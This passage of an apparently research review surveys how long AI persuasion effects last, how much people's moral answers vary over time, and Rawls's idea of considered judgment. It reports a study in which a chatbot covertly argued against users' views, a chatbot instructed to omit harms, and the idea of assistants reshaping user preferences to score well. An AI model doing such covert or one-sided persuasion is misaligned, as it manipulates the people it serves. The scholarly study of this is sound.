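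Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Readers of long, rapid messages have less opportunity to think of objections, and according to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions formed with little thought shouldn't last. But the share of the effect that lasted was at least as large for the AI as for the humans. This is slight evidence against the theory, though the human figure is too imprecise to test it properly.

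A developer who recorded people's answers right after such conversations would have measured a 12.9-point change in opinion, of which only 1.9 points remained ten months later.

### Donations and opinions

In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence relative to the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the same people received another £1 and chose again. This time the researchers detected no effect of either kind of conversation. The AI's lead over the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7 pence to 1.4, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so up to a third of the original lead could have remained undetected.

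This does not show that the donors' opinions of the charity had faded too. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) compared effects on attitudes and behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. AI conversations made participants up to 20 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero. With so few versions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected.

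The attitude changes came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A conversation can therefore get a sympathiser to act once without changing their opinion. To find out whether views about AI rules persist, researchers have to ask about the views themselves, because donations and signatures are not good substitutes.

### The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy

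The AI's main advantage over the debaters seems to have been how much information it could supply. It made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had spent eight hours being coached against it.

The researchers also compared 13 groups of conversations, each defined by the kind of persuader and the experiment. Differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while differences in the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Leaving out the false claims therefore made the prediction worse, when it should have improved it if people had been responding to the truth of what they read. Participants were also poor at noticing errors, as the proportion of false claims in a conversation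 was almost unrelated to whether they felt that their partner had made things up.

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, assessed more than 466,000 of the models' claims and rated 81% as accurate. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any other instruction did, but also less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction and 78% without it.

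False claims could have caused the extra persuasion, or they could be only a side effect of producing so many claims. To find out, the researchers told one model to use invented information. This raised its share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points and made it no more persuasive. The result favours the side-effect explanation, but the test was weak because the increase was so small.

It's less clear why a large number of claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little, or more claims may make it likelier that one of them matters to a particular person. People may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, which would be a poor reason to change their minds. All the evidence concerns the immediate effect, and neither research team reports whether people who read more claims kept more of their new opinion.

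A developer who uses a chatbot to brief participants should therefore count the points on each side as well as check that they are accurate. A briefing with 20 true statements in favour of a rule and five against it would probably move people towards the rule, even if the chatbot never recommended anything.

### Testing the two decay curves

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also surveyed some participants again after one month. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% of the immediate effect remained after one set of conversations and 42% after another. Together with the ten-month result, these figures allow a rough test of the exponential and power curves.

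The calculations use the midpoint, 39%, as the share of the effect left after one month. Exponential decay shrinks the effect to 39% of its size every month, leaving 0.39¹⁰, or about 0.01%, after ten months. For the power curve, solving (1 + 30)^(−k) = 0.39 for day 30 gives k ≈ 0.274, so the share left on day 300 is 301^(−0.274), or about 21%. If the effect instead levelled off after the first month, 39% would still be left. The last column applies each share to the 12.9-point effect of the 2026 experiments.

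| | After 1 month | After 10 months | Points left of 12.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 39% | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| Power curve | 39% | 21% | 2.7 |
| Level after one month | 39% | 39% | 5.0 |
| Observed | 36–42% | 14% (3% to 26%) | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |

Only the power curve gives a figure inside the observed range. Some people answered after five months instead of ten, but the exponential curve is too low even then, leaving only 0.9%. A slower exponential doesn't fit either, because to leave 14% after ten months it would have to leave 82% after one, about twice what the researchers found.

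However, the one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies. The 2025 conversations were shorter, at about nine minutes, and used an older model with a mix of persuasion strategies, while every model in the 2026 policy experiments was instructed to focus on information. Nobody knows how much of the 2026 effect was left after one month. If it was 25%, the power curve predicts 10% after ten months, and if it was 60%, the curve predicts 43%, which is too high. The evidence against exponential decay is more robust, because an exponential curve reaches even the bottom of the observed range only if at least 70% of the effect was left after a month.

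The result is therefore good evidence that opinion changes fade quickly at first and slowly later, and weaker evidence for any particular formula.

### Dialogues whose effects seemed to last

The best-known evidence that these changes can last comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories each discussed one with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their own arguments with evidence. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average, according to Neuroscience News. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later.

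The figures above are from the original publication. The study's public dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), has included a correction file since September 2026, and its abstract now lists 2,044 believers with complete answers in the main analyses.

Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tested something closer to guided reflection. Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong. In their experiment, 400 people in the United States talked to a chatbot for about 12 minutes. For half, the chatbot introduced three parts of intellectual humility: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being open to opposing views, and being willing to revise beliefs. It asked them to apply these to examples and then to think of their own. The other half talked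 about health care, pets or firefighters.

On a seven-point scale, the first group's humility scores rose by 0.19 points more than the control group's. Two weeks later, when 346 people had completed all three surveys, the difference was still 0.19 points. The estimated retained share is therefore about 100%, but the margin of error on the change between the two later surveys is about 0.09 points either way, so the effect could have fallen by almost half without the researchers detecting it. Coppock found about that much fading for ordinary messages over ten days.

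The questions are a bigger problem. Participants rated statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" after a chatbot had spent 12 minutes teaching them that this is a good attitude. Two weeks later they might remember the lesson and agree with the statement without being any quicker to change their minds. Mahjabin and Baten point out that nobody has a good behavioural test of general intellectual humility, and they cite research suggesting that the wish to look good has little influence on answers to such scales. But even if a scale works well in ordinary use, people can easily give the "correct" answers after a lesson on its contents.

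### A chatbot that always pushed towards the middle

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report an effect that grew over time. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One was a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four rounds, the chatbot tried to change their judgment of the act. In the other four, the control condition, a different chatbot talked about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts again.

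The persuasive chatbot argued that the act was less serious if the first rating was above 5, and more serious if the rating was below 5. For a rating of exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. So it always pushed extreme ratings towards the middle of the scale, where regression to the mean would move them anyway.

| Average rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
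| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| All control acts (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The stable average in the control ratings could hide regression to the mean, because it combines acts that people had first rated high with acts they had first rated low. If the high ratings fell and the low ones rose, the changes would largely cancel out. Regression to the mean also raises the researchers' overall "persuasion index" much more in the persuasive rounds than in the control rounds. In the persuasive rounds, the index counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, which for extreme ratings means any movement towards the middle. In the control rounds, it counts only upward movement as positive, so the rises and falls would again largely cancel out.

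Teng and colleagues address the problem in their supplement by comparing acts with similar initial ratings. They split the control acts into those participants had first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Immediately after the conversations, only the ratings that the chatbot had argued about had changed, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. The absence of regression at that stage also makes sense, because people can remember a rating they gave five minutes earlier.

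Two weeks later they probably couldn't, and the control ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen significantly. The ratings that the chatbot had argued down hardly changed, which the researchers take as a sign that persuasion persisted independently of regression to the mean. But the difference between the two sets of ratings had shrunk because the control ratings moved more. In the researchers' own test, the two sets changed differently over the two weeks (p = 0.033).

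Right after the conversation, the lenient chatbot had lowered ratings by 0.50 points, and two weeks later they were 0.67 points below their starting level. If the comparable control ratings had fallen by, say, 0.50 points by then, only 0.17 points of the difference would be due to the chatbot, about a third of the original effect. The researchers report no test of the change from before the conversation to the follow-up that uses the split controls, so the real share is unknown. The effect in the stricter direction was larger, at 1.25 points, and some of it may well have survived. But the control ratings for that direction also drifted upwards, and only about half of the participants had any rating low enough for the chatbot to raise.

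The claim that the effect strengthened has even less support. In both directions, ratings did not differ significantly between right after the conversation and two weeks later. The researchers base the claim on standardised effect sizes, which were larger at the follow-up, but the averages had moved only about 0.2 points further, in the direction expected from regression to the mean. Testing for strengthening requires measuring how the gap between the persuasive and neutral conversations changed from one survey to the next. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) uses such a test for 444 people over two weeks.

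Teng and colleagues also suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than human influence, because an earlier experiment found that people conform to others' opinions for no more than three days. But this compares separate studies that used different tasks. Hackenburg and colleagues compared human and AI persuaders in the same experiments and found no reliable difference in the share of the effect that lasted.

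### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People who use a chatbot every day could meet the same argument many times, and repetition might sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for another eight weeks. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others had no such instructions. At the end, some people with an unmodified chatbot had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

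Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

This was a weaker test of repetition than the researchers had planned. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and the subject never came up for 40% of that group. The relevant passages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. The result mainly shows that a chatbot that waits for a natural opening gets few chances to persuade.

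Even so, the effect showed no sign of accumulating. Weekly surveys showed no upward trend. Velez and colleagues also used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third of the covert group received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

One reason may be that each small effect faded before the next one arrived. The covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, 0.06 among those with an opening in the last seven days, and 0.03 among everyone. Hill and colleagues similarly found that advertisements on the day before an election had by far the most influence per viewing. However, Velez and colleagues made their comparison only after seeing the results,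 and people who happen to discuss money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't.

The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted.

### Social media over nine weeks

An earlier trial on the same platform produced more evidence on durability than the main experiment. For about a week in July 2026, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It argued to a random half that social media is good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. The researchers then asked the same five questions in six more surveys, each answered by between 2,300 and 2,900 people. The table shows the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. Positive figures mean movement towards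 the chatbot's position.

| Weeks since first survey | All five questions | "Scientists agree that social media is harmful" | "More good than harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

After three weeks, 58% of the overall effect remained, and after nine weeks 16% remained, which was not reliably different from zero. The researchers hadn't registered this trial in advance. The first survey took place while the instructions were still active, so some people answered days after their conversation and others may have talked to the chatbot again afterwards.

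The estimates from the seven surveys are too imprecise to determine the shape of the decay. If 58% of the effect remains at three weeks, an exponential curve predicts an effect of 0.03 at nine weeks, and a power curve predicts 0.08. The observed effect at nine weeks was 0.03, with a standard error of 0.04, so either curve could be right.

The effect lasted longer on some questions than on others. The chatbot made people less likely to say that scientists consider social media harmful, and more than half of that change remained eight weeks later. Their overall judgment of whether social media does more good than harm changed only slightly at first, and that change was close to zero from the fifth week. Both changes were measured in the same people after the same conversation, so neither the participants nor the interval can explain the difference. Dowling, Henderson and Miller similarly found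 that people remembered new facts after their opinions had drifted back. Here, though, the lasting belief came from a chatbot instructed to leave out the harms.

### Topic, interval or measure

| Conversation | What people rated | Time since | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility (Mahjabin and Baten) | Their own attitude to being wrong | 2 weeks | about 100%, possibly half |
| Moral judgments (Teng and colleagues) | How immoral an act is | 2 weeks | unclear |
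| UK policy, 2025 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Policy proposals | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | Whether a theory is true | 2 months | effect still present |
| Social media (Velez and colleagues) | A mixture of facts and judgments | 9 weeks | 16% |
| UK policy, 2026 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Policy proposals | 5–10 months | 14% |

Differences in follow-up time explain part of the disagreement. Two of the results that suggest little or no fading come from surveys taken only two weeks after the conversations, and nobody has surveyed those participants again. But timing doesn't explain why the effect of the conspiracy dialogues was still present after two months, while conversations about UK policy had lost about 60% of their effect after one month.

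The kind of question seems to matter more. Whether a conspiracy took place is a factual matter, and a believer who learns that the main evidence is false has a lasting reason to doubt the theory. With a policy proposal, people can remember every new fact and still return to their old view. A comparison within the social media trial supports this explanation. The conspiracy dialogues were also more personal, since the model replied to each participant's own arguments. This personalization is less likely to be the main reason, because Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that giving a model information about the participant added less than half a point to its immediate effect. They didn't test whether it made the effect last longer.

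The choice of measure can also suggest differences that don't exist. People can repeat a lesson about humility more easily than they can act on it. In the moral experiment, the chatbot also had a small immediate effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the person in each story. Two weeks later, the researchers' overall index no longer showed that effect, but it still showed one on the moral ratings, which were the only ratings the chatbot's instructions had targeted.

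To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people about facts, policies and themselves after the same conversation, then again after two weeks and after several months. Until someone does that, the UK policy results are the best guide for a developer who asks people how an AI system should behave, because the answers are usually preferences, not facts.

Even that guide comes from conversations in which the chatbot argued for one side. The social media trial also included a balanced chatbot. More than a thousand people discussed a contested subject with it, then answered the same questions for nine weeks. But the researchers used them as the comparison group and had no group that skipped the conversation, so the trial can't show whether balanced discussion with an AI changes opinions or how long any changes last.

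## How much moral judgments vary when nobody tries to change them

Suppose a quarter of the people who attended a session on AI rules give a different answer when the developer asks them again a month later. The effect of the session may have faded, or that many might have answered differently anyway. Subtracting a control group's average change shows how the group changed as a whole, but not how to interpret the individual switches. To interpret those, the developer needs a baseline for how often people change their answers when nobody has argued with them or asked them to deliberate.

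### The same patients in every session

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured such a baseline by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They ran two online studies with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs, and six appeared every time, with the positions and the order of the details shuffled so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The researchers intended three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to divide people. In one easy pair, one patient would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while the other would gain five years and had none.

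In the larger study, 52 people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs, on average, and 86% to 88% of the time on the divisive ones. Only five of them gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. In the smaller study, with 19 people, only one pair really divided the participants, and on average they gave their usual answer to it 90% of the time. The abstract reports that people departed from their usual answer on controversial cases around 10% to 18% of the time, but the averages in the paper's tables range from 10% to 14%.

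Keswani and colleagues used the same design with more people and more details about each patient, including past crimes and drinking habits. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair of patients. It was lowest when nearly all the details favoured the same patient.

These figures probably understate how unstable people are. The researchers identify a person's usual answer from the same showings they then score, so chance makes people look consistent when there are few showings. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would score 66% on average over six showings, the minimum in the larger group. Dropout also makes people look more stable, because those who keep coming back are probably more careful than those who don't.

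*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) examined a different kind of moral question from kidney allocation, using sacrificial dilemmas in which causing one person's death would save five others. The researchers asked 288 people, almost all of them British, to rate six such acts on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not", then asked again about a week later. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they were more than small shifts around the midpoint. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one judgment.

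*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that answers to dilemmas about killing were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality. In five studies covering 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that attitudes were more stable when people saw them as moral matters, even after adjusting for how certain and how knowledgeable people felt. If participants regard a chatbot's behaviour as a matter of taste, their answers about it may therefore vary more than the answers about kidneys.

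### A steady average with hundreds of switchers

Even an instability of 15% makes many people appear to change their minds. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 people favour a rule and 400 oppose it. Nobody's view changes, but each time they answer, each person has a 15% chance of giving the opposite of their usual answer.

| | Usually in favour (600) | Usually against (400) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour, first survey | 510 | 60 | 570 |
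| In favour, second survey | 510 | 60 | 570 |
| Different answers in the two surveys | 153 | 102 | 255 |

Suppose 60% of people support a position, and each person has an independent 15% chance of giving the opposite answer by mistake in each of two surveys. Measured support would be 57% both times, still a majority, but about a quarter of people would give two different answers. That rate is higher than 15% because a mistake in either survey, but not both, produces a change (2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5%).

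The 14% figures from the dilemmas and the kidney study aren't directly comparable. In the dilemmas, 14% of judgments reversed between two surveys, whereas in the kidney study, 14% of answers departed from the person's usual answer. Because people in the kidney study differed widely in how stable they were, its 14% corresponds to about 20% of people changing their answer between any two showings. Another 11% of the dilemma ratings moved onto or off a neutral midpoint, which the kidney study didn't offer.

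Random slips leave the retained share, the proportion of a session's effect that lasts, unchanged only if people slip equally often in both surveys. If people slip 15% of the time, a real 10-point rise in support shows up as 7 points, because some new supporters answer "against" by mistake and some remaining opponents answer "in favour". If 5 real points are left a month later, they show up as 3.5, and the ratio is still 50%. But if fresh arguments make people answer more consistently right after the session, slips shrink the immediate effect less than the later one, and the change looks less durable than it is.

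Slips may also be more common in one direction. If supporters of the rule gave the opposite answer 20% of the time and opponents 10%, both surveys would show 52% support instead of the true 60%. Researchers couldn't detect this error by repeating the survey or correct it by using a larger sample.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this kind of bias affects the ratings that companies use to train chatbots. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. In a dataset where people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict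 on 18.6% of the requests.

This is a good reason not to assume that noise always cancels out, but it doesn't prove that the inconsistent raters erred toward leniency. The study counts only gaps of at least 15 points, so someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 will rarely count as inconsistent. Consistency and severity could go together for that reason alone. Dropping the inconsistent raters might then leave an unusually strict group instead of a mixed one.

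### Whether people change how they decide

People could keep choosing the same patient in the repeated pairs while changing how they weigh the details. To detect this, both kidney studies also used the pairs that appeared only once. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then had the models from different sessions predict what the person would choose in thousands of other pairs. Model stability measures how far those predictions agree. Keswani and colleagues correct it for agreement by chance:

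model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model of someone's Monday choices and a model of their Thursday choices make the same prediction for 85 of 100 new pairs, and chance alone would produce 50 matches. Model stability is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

A model fitted to 60 choices only approximates how a person chooses, so even a perfectly consistent person would score below 100%. To estimate how far below, Boerstler and colleagues simulated a chooser who always applied the same ranked rules, such as favouring the patient who had waited longer and considering dependents only in a tie. The table gives the average agreement between models, without the correction for chance.

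| Models compared | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated chooser, different sessions | 88% | 89% |
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Different people, all sessions | 75% | 73% |

The models of real people agreed with each other 7 to 9 points less than the models of the simulated chooser. Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the simulated chooser never made mistakes, and a person with fixed priorities who made a mistake on one hard case in seven would also produce models that disagreed more. A fairer test would have added such mistakes to the simulation.

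Surprisingly, people also agreed with themselves across sessions only slightly more than they agreed with strangers. But the comparison exaggerates the similarity, because the models used to compare strangers drew on all of each person's sessions. They therefore contained less error than the models used to compare a person with themselves, which each drew on a single session.

Keswani and colleagues found that model stability fell as the time between sessions grew. Slips at a constant rate would not by themselves produce this decline, because two sessions would agree equally well whether they were two days or eight days apart. However, the correlation was weak (−0.12), and a longer gap usually also meant more practice in between.

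Over months and years, the results depend on what researchers measure. *Moralized Rationality* describes a scale that measures how much people treat relying on logic and evidence as a moral issue. Scores correlated at 0.75 with a retest two months later in one group and at 0.79 with a retest four months later in another, so there was no sign of drift. *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* reports a correlation of only 0.53 between students' moral decisions in their first and last years of college, even with a method meant to filter out much of the random error, so many of these young adults probably changed over the four years. The kidney studies lasted two weeks at most, which is too short to show such change.

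Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained AI models on part of the data and tested them on the rest. When the models learned from each person's own choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points when a single language model learned from everyone's choices. The paper writes these gaps as "5-16%", but they are differences in percentage points.

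Much of that gap may be unavoidable, because even a perfect model of someone's usual view will mispredict 15% of their answers if they depart from it 15% of the time. But for the least stable group, models trained on a single session tended to become less accurate as they predicted later choices. This happened for three of the four sessions tested, which again suggests that a constant rate of slips was not the only cause of the errors.

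### Why the answers vary

The best-supported cause is that some choices are close. Both kidney studies estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail. In their model, the probability of choosing patient A depends on the weighted difference D between the patients:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.2 to each year of life gained and 0.6 to each dependent. Patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, but B has three more dependents, so D = 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2 and the person chooses A 55% of the time. If A would gain 20 more years and the patients were otherwise alike, D would be 4 and the person would choose A 98% of the time. The person's answers can therefore be almost random for one pair and almost constant for another, even though the weights haven't changed. On the divisive pairs in the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues,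 people were more stable when their estimated weights separated the patients more clearly (a correlation of 0.43). Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern after estimating the weights from pairs that weren't repeated, which avoids using the same answers twice.

People also seem to be less consistent about close calls when they judge AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% of the time if they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the researchers found the slight preferences too unreliable to use when testing their models.

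Close calls show most precisely where a person draws the line between two options, so discarding them loses information. Some of the apparent instability may also come from the question format. Neither kidney study let participants answer that both patients had an equal claim, so someone who was indifferent had to pick one, and could pick differently each time without changing their view.

Inattention explains less of this variation than one might expect. Both kidney studies threw out sessions in which people failed an attention check. Boerstler and colleagues also had participants in their larger study confirm each choice. Participants went back to change their choice less than 2% of the time, so stray clicks were rare. Excluding quick answers did not make people look more stable. On one divisive pair, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared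 with 9.1 for the rest, which suggests hesitation more than haste. But Keswani and colleagues found that the least stable people decided faster than those who also gave unstable answers but whose models stayed similar, so carelessness may still matter for some.

People who pay attention can also have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who scored the same exchange, a greeting and a polite reply, as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to identical content, they classed 57% as "non-attitudes", meaning answers with no preference behind them, and 32% as preferences formed on the spot. This classification depends on the researchers' judgment of which content could support a real preference.

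Practice may lead people to decide more simply. Someone might weigh dependents, waiting time and life expectancy in the first session, and look only at life expectancy by the fifth. Keswani and colleagues found a modest shift of this kind among the people who answered the repeated pairs most consistently. They may have got tired, or making many choices may have helped them work out what mattered to them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a review of how preferences change, notes that choosing alters preferences mostly when they are weak or uncertain, as they may well be for people who have never thought about allocating kidneys. At the end, the consistent participants rated more details as important than their choices seemed to depend on. This fits fatigue, but people may also simply overstate how much they consider, so the ratings don't show which explanation is right.

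Finally, some people may really have changed their moral views. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked a third time, a week after the second survey. If the changes were real and lasting, people who switched between the first two surveys should be no more likely than others to switch again. In the example with 1,000 people, by contrast, half of those who switched would switch again, compared with 17% of the rest, because an unusual answer tends to be followed by the usual one. In the actual dilemmas, the odds of reversing in the third survey were about five times as high for judgments that had already reversed once, so most of the first reversals were probably not lasting changes of mind.

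Participants' own reports also suggest that real changes of mind account for a minority of the reversals within a few weeks. Only 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them, and those people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. These figures may be too low, because people don't always know why they change their answers.

### Which answer an AI should follow

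Keswani and colleagues ask what an AI system that learns from people's choices should do when someone chooses patient A in May and patient B in June. It could follow the earlier answer, the later one, an average, or none of these, and each option depends on an assumption about why the answer changed.

| The AI follows | Assumption | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier answer | The change came from tiredness, mood or undue influence | Holding people to a view they have outgrown |
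| The later answer | The person learned or thought more in the meantime | Favouring whoever influenced the person last |
| An average or majority | The person has one view and sometimes slips | Blending two views if the person really changed |
| Neither | The answers don't reveal a settled view, or a better standard exists | Someone else must choose the standard |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the first two options with a woman who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it respects her deliberate plan but overrides what she wants now. If it orders the food, it respects her current wishes, but a system trained to satisfy people's later preferences can also score well by changing those preferences, for example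 by soothing her worries about her health until she is happy with fast food. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of handling changing preferences and find that each either risks such influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

Averaging several answers works well if they vary because of random slips. With a 15% chance of a slip each time, the majority of three answers is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong less than 3% of the time. This assumes that the slips are independent, so five answers given in one tired evening would help less. Averaging across sessions also requires people to return, and most participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues completed fewer than three valid sessions. If someone changed their mind after the third of five sessions, the majority would still reflect their old view.

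An AI that follows neither answer could wait until the person has settled on a view, or try to work out what they would want if they were better informed. Carroll and colleagues point out that the second approach requires someone to decide which version of the person has authority. Since choices alone don't show why someone's answer changed, Keswani and colleagues want future studies to also collect people's reasons. Even knowing why an answer changed may not settle what the AI should do. If a person is indifferent between two patients, either choice represents that person's values faithfully, but Boerstler and colleagues note that the choice still matters to the patients.

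## Whether an opinion that lasts is a considered one

Repeating a survey shows whether people still hold an opinion, but not whether they had good grounds for it. Organisers who consult the public usually want considered judgments, which people form by weighing the relevant reasons and would still endorse if they saw those reasons again. Durability looks like a convenient sign of a considered judgment. Someone who has thought a question through has reasons that don't depend on the occasion, so the opinion should survive a few months, a change of mood and a friend's disagreement. If it disappears within weeks, it probably came from something else, such as the last speaker's eloquence or a wish to get along with the group.

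Even if this argument from stability is right, it only casts doubt on opinions that fade. It gives no reason to trust the ones that last, since prejudices last too.

### What Rawls asked of a considered judgment

The philosopher John Rawls built his moral theory on considered judgments, and his first account of them includes a test of stability. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he looked for reasonable moral principles by starting from judgments that competent people already make. For a judgment to count, the person making it must have nothing to fear or gain from the outcome, must have looked carefully into the facts, and must feel certain of the answer. Everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to put their side. Competent people must also give the same answer to similar cases at other times and places, so if they decide one way one day and the other way the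 next, neither answer is a considered judgment.

By that standard, answers to the divisive kidney cases would not count as considered, because people contradicted themselves too often. But Rawls also left out hypothetical cases, preferred cases that are not especially difficult, and asked for stability only where one could reasonably expect it. Developers mostly want the public's help with unfamiliar, hard questions, so unstable answers may reflect that difficulty more than a lack of thought.

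Rawls justified the condition on the grounds that it is unreasonable to trust a judgment when competent people disagree about it. That reason applies better to disagreement between people than to one person's change of mind. Someone who answers differently in May and November may be better informed in November, and Rawls describes a competent judge as always willing to reconsider in light of new evidence and reasons.

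Rawls later put less weight on time. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), he defines considered judgments by the conditions in which people make them. He excludes judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain, and his definition does not mention stability. People start with their considered judgments, compare them with general principles, and revise whichever seems less secure until the two agree. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot should always obey its user, but also that it should not write a threatening letter for one, has to give up or qualify one of these views. Rawls calls the end point reflective equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the search for it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

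In the more demanding version of reflective equilibrium, people also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and may end up far from where they began. Rawls (1971), in the original edition of *A Theory of Justice*, says that the equilibrium "is not necessarily stable", because further examination can upset it. He also leaves open whether the path people's reflection takes affects where they end up. The health insurance experiment by Druckman and colleagues gives a reason to worry that it does, since people who chose their own reading ended up on different sides depending on which argument they saw first.

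Rawls therefore supports only a modest version of the argument from stability. A change of answer counts against the earlier answer if nothing relevant has happened in between. If the person has heard a good new argument, reflection ought to produce a change.

This theory does not apply directly to a public consultation. Rawls was working out a theory with his reader, and says that only their two views count for his purposes. A philosophy paper also titled *Reflective Equilibrium* defends a "modestly public" alternative, in which public opinion supplies considered judgments about particular cases. It argues that the public is better suited to this task than philosophers because the public's judgments are less influenced by commitments to principles. This is a reason to consult the public about cases, but not to accept whatever general rule a group favours after an hour.

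### The case for trusting the fresh opinion

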